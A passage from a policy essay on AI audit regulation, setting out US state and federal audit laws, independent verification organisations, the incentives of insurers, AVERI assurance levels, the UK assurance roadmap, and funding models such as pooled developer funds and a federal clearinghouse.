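| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Requires frontier developers to have annual independent audits |
| California SB 813 | Enacted | Sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | Creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029; only those on it may do covered audits from then on |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | Orders a study of how to license auditors |
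| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Includes a section on audits by independent verification organisations |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Asks six companies to hire an external auditor |

Illinois creates the most direct demand for evaluation standards because developers there must buy an audit every year, and an annual audit can include very little testing if nobody specifies the tests. The law also covers auditors' access and the publication of results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, which advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones.

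California's governor signed both of that state's bills on 9 September (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026), so an auditor who has to register might spend the whole audit reading procedures. An evaluator who counts wrong refunds for a shop would probably not need to register, unless another state law required the shop to have that check.

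SB 813 could still lead to a test standard. The Transparency Coalition reports that a state agency will bring together working groups to write standards and procedures for the verification organisations. The groups could specify how to sample tasks or score cheating, but they might equally cover only qualifications and paperwork.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because California would have its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. The alliance's concern has a precedent in the boiler that carried 22 stamps, but Congress could take years to act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was only a discussion draft in June. In the U.S. Senate, the VET AI Act defines external assurance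 as an independent and impartial evaluation, a definition that doesn't depend on the quality of the test.

Another proposal would have CAISI test frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. For example, if the deadline were 30 days and a proper evaluation took 45, the developer could do so with the evaluation two-thirds done.

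Many of these proposals draw on the idea of an independent verification organisation. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems achieve them, and developers choose whether to take part. Participating developers get a trusted label and "legal clarity".

The legal benefit is the most controversial part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages, and verification costs $2 million a year but comes with legal protection that cuts the damages to $10 million. The developer gains $38 million a year even if verification prevents no harm, while the people it injures receive $40 million less.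 The developer would also have a strong incentive to choose the most lenient verifier.

Legal clarity need not mean immunity, and a strict standard might prevent more harm than the legal protection does to victims. But a legislature can't know this until someone has written the standard. The centre, a digital rights group, adds in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to measure. This is a good reason not to offer legal protection before working out the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop for a developer's other duties.

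### Which losses could create demand

Buyer demand produced standards in earlier industries when losses were frequent and traceable, a few powerful organisations could refuse a product, and checkers could test products against the requirements in advance and afford to give a client a failing result. Several of these conditions hold for ordinary failures of AI products, but almost none hold for rare catastrophes.

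Insurers have more reason than individual owners to pay for standards because they see failures more often. Suppose that each year one AI refund agent in 50 fails seriously, for example after a bad update that pays customers twice, and that each failure costs $100,000. As with boilers, a single owner would rarely see a failure, but an insurer of 5,000 shops would pay about 100 claims a year, or $10 million. If better tests prevented half of these failures, the insurer would save $5 million a year, more than enough to fund a standard that cost $2 million to write.

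These losses are also fairly easy to trace, because the agent's logs record which payment it made and what it had read beforehand. Blame is harder to assign, because the fault may lie in the developer's model, the vendor's harness or the shop's own policy. Fraud also raises the same problem that cyber insurers face, since fraudsters change their methods once the agent can block the old ones.

AI agents can also fail at the same time, which boilers rarely did. If 4,000 of the 5,000 shops use agents built on the same model, one bad update to that model could cost the insurer $400 million in a week, as much as 40 years of normal claims. The insurer might require a new test after every update, which would create strong demand for a quick and repeatable method, or it might refuse to cover the risk.

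Few organisations can yet influence the whole market by refusing an AI product. Deployers are as scattered as the customers who ask for SOC 2 reports, and specialist AI insurance is new. But an evaluator can check many requirements, such as a clean sandbox or a minimum number of trials, before any loss occurs. Whether she can afford to fail a client depends on who pays and how many clients she has, as it did for the credit rating agencies.

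Suppose each of five frontier developers has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion a year for each developer. But even an insurer that covered all five would see a catastrophe only about once a century, so it could not learn from claims which tests worked.

The insurer would also bear little of the loss. If each policy paid at most $1 billion, the insurer would expect to pay $2 million a year per developer, a thousandth of the expected loss to society. Higher limits would help, and Trout's evidence on pollution suggests that insurers inspect when one disaster could ruin them. But a developer with $200 billion in assets could pay only a fifth of the damage, even if a court held it fully liable.

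Most victims of a biological weapon made with an AI system's help would not be the developer's customers, so they could not have refused the product or asked for a test. Governments would have to ask on their behalf, as the FDA did for patients. Insurers and large deployers might therefore pay for a good standard for testing whether AI systems issue wrong refunds, while nobody pays for one for testing whether they help people make biological weapons.

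### AVERI's assurance levels

A buyer who receives an audit report needs to know how much to rely on it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers.

| Level | What a buyer gets | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings mainly about a particular system, which rely heavily on information from the developer | Yes; it matches the best current practice |
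| AAL-2 | A broader view of risks across the company, with more access to private information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider and deeper check that takes fewer of the company's claims for granted | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | No |

The levels describe confidence in the audit's findings, so a higher level doesn't mean a safer company. An AAL-2 audit could find serious problems that an AAL-1 audit missed. A purchasing department that asked only for an AAL-2 audit, without checking what it found, would make the same mistake as a customer who asks for a SOC 2 report and never reads it.

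The levels also don't specify a test method. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, partly so that a company can't dictate how they judge it. This protects auditors' independence, but two honest auditors working at the same level could produce results that can't be compared.

Higher levels depend heavily on access to private information. The EU's Code of Practice also asks developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Brookings, a US think tank, argues that access alone is not evidence. An auditor might receive a million logs, read 50 that the developer recommended, and accurately report "full access". A standard would have to specify how to choose the logs, what to look for and what counts as a failure.

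Brundage and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They want audits to follow a standardised, traceable process that protects construct and ecological validity. They also want each finding to list its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. If the refund vendor replaced the model behind its agent, for instance, the old result would lapse immediately rather than at the next annual audit. A standards committee could start by deciding which changes are big enough to count, since someone still has to.

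### The UK's roadmap

The UK government decided to start with third-party evaluators. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimates that 524 companies provided AI assurance in the UK in 2024 and that the sector employs about 12,500 people. The department found that the quality of their services was unclear and that evaluators struggled to get information from the companies they assessed.

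The department considered three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms. It chose to begin with the professionals and judged the market too immature for the other two. It warned that certifying a process now might imply a consensus that does not exist. In cybersecurity, certification under one well-known scheme took an average of six months to a year, and the cost deterred many firms.

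Brown would accredit firms first, but the department says there are too few standards to accredit them against. Both have a point. The market is stuck because accreditors need a standard, but buyers have little reason to pay for one until they can find evaluators they trust to apply it.

In 2026 the government set up a consortium to carry out some of the plan. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the consortium's tasks, which include a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a study of what information evaluators need. Its members include the national standards body, UKAS and the National Physical Laboratory, so it has people who know how to write a test method. But writing one is not among its listed tasks, and its initial term is one year. Without a shared test method, two well-trained evaluators could follow the code of ethics and still give the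 same refund agent very different scores.

The roadmap also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance tools, because market incentives to develop them were weak. The government expects the assurance market to grow nearly 19-fold, from £1.01 billion to £18.8 billion by 2035, if barriers to AI adoption come down. In the same BCS announcement, techUK's representative predicts sixfold growth. These forecasts differ by a factor of three, so they are a poor basis for assuming that the market will soon pay for its own standards.

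### A fund pooled by developers

Developers could also pay into a common fund. *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This would reduce the antitrust concerns that can arise when competitors pool their money. The AI Safety Fund started in a similar way, with the independent Meridian Institute running it.

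The fund would set minimum criteria for assessors, such as experience in attacking models to find their weaknesses and good internal security. It would also keep a list of approved evaluation methods and update it as the technology changed. The list makes this plan more useful for test standards than most others, because assessors would have to use a method that someone had examined. Each method would still need precise wording and approval by a recognised body to qualify as a standard.

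Pooling developers' payments makes an evaluator only somewhat less dependent on any one developer. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund would lose 20% of its income when one left. Multi-year commitments from developers would make threats to leave less effective, and so would money from governments or insurers. The nonprofit would also have to choose the assessors itself, or developers could still pick the ones they liked.

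### The clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists wants a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers who opted in would pay fees to support the system but would not choose their auditors.

Neutral assignment of auditors would prevent the kind of shopping that helped issuers get undeserved credit ratings, because a developer could not try several auditors and publish only the most favourable result. It would also remove much of the commercial pressure on auditors to be lenient, since developers could not reward them with repeat business.

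The scheme's weak point is that developers can stay out if they expect a bad result, or leave if they get one. Governments could reduce this problem by buying only from developers that take part, which would make the scheme hard to avoid even though the law wouldn't require it.

There may also be too little work to support many auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released four major models a year, ten accredited firms would split 20 audits, or two each. The institute therefore suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The Federation of American Scientists is less confident in government agencies because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed them to more partisan influence. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so it would not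 fully escape that influence.

Both routes would need a test method, and the clearinghouse could help pay for one. If each of the 20 audits cost $1 million, a 10% levy would raise $2 million a year, enough for one standard at the cost assumed earlier. Developers would share the cost in proportion to their audits, and those outside the scheme could use the standard for free.
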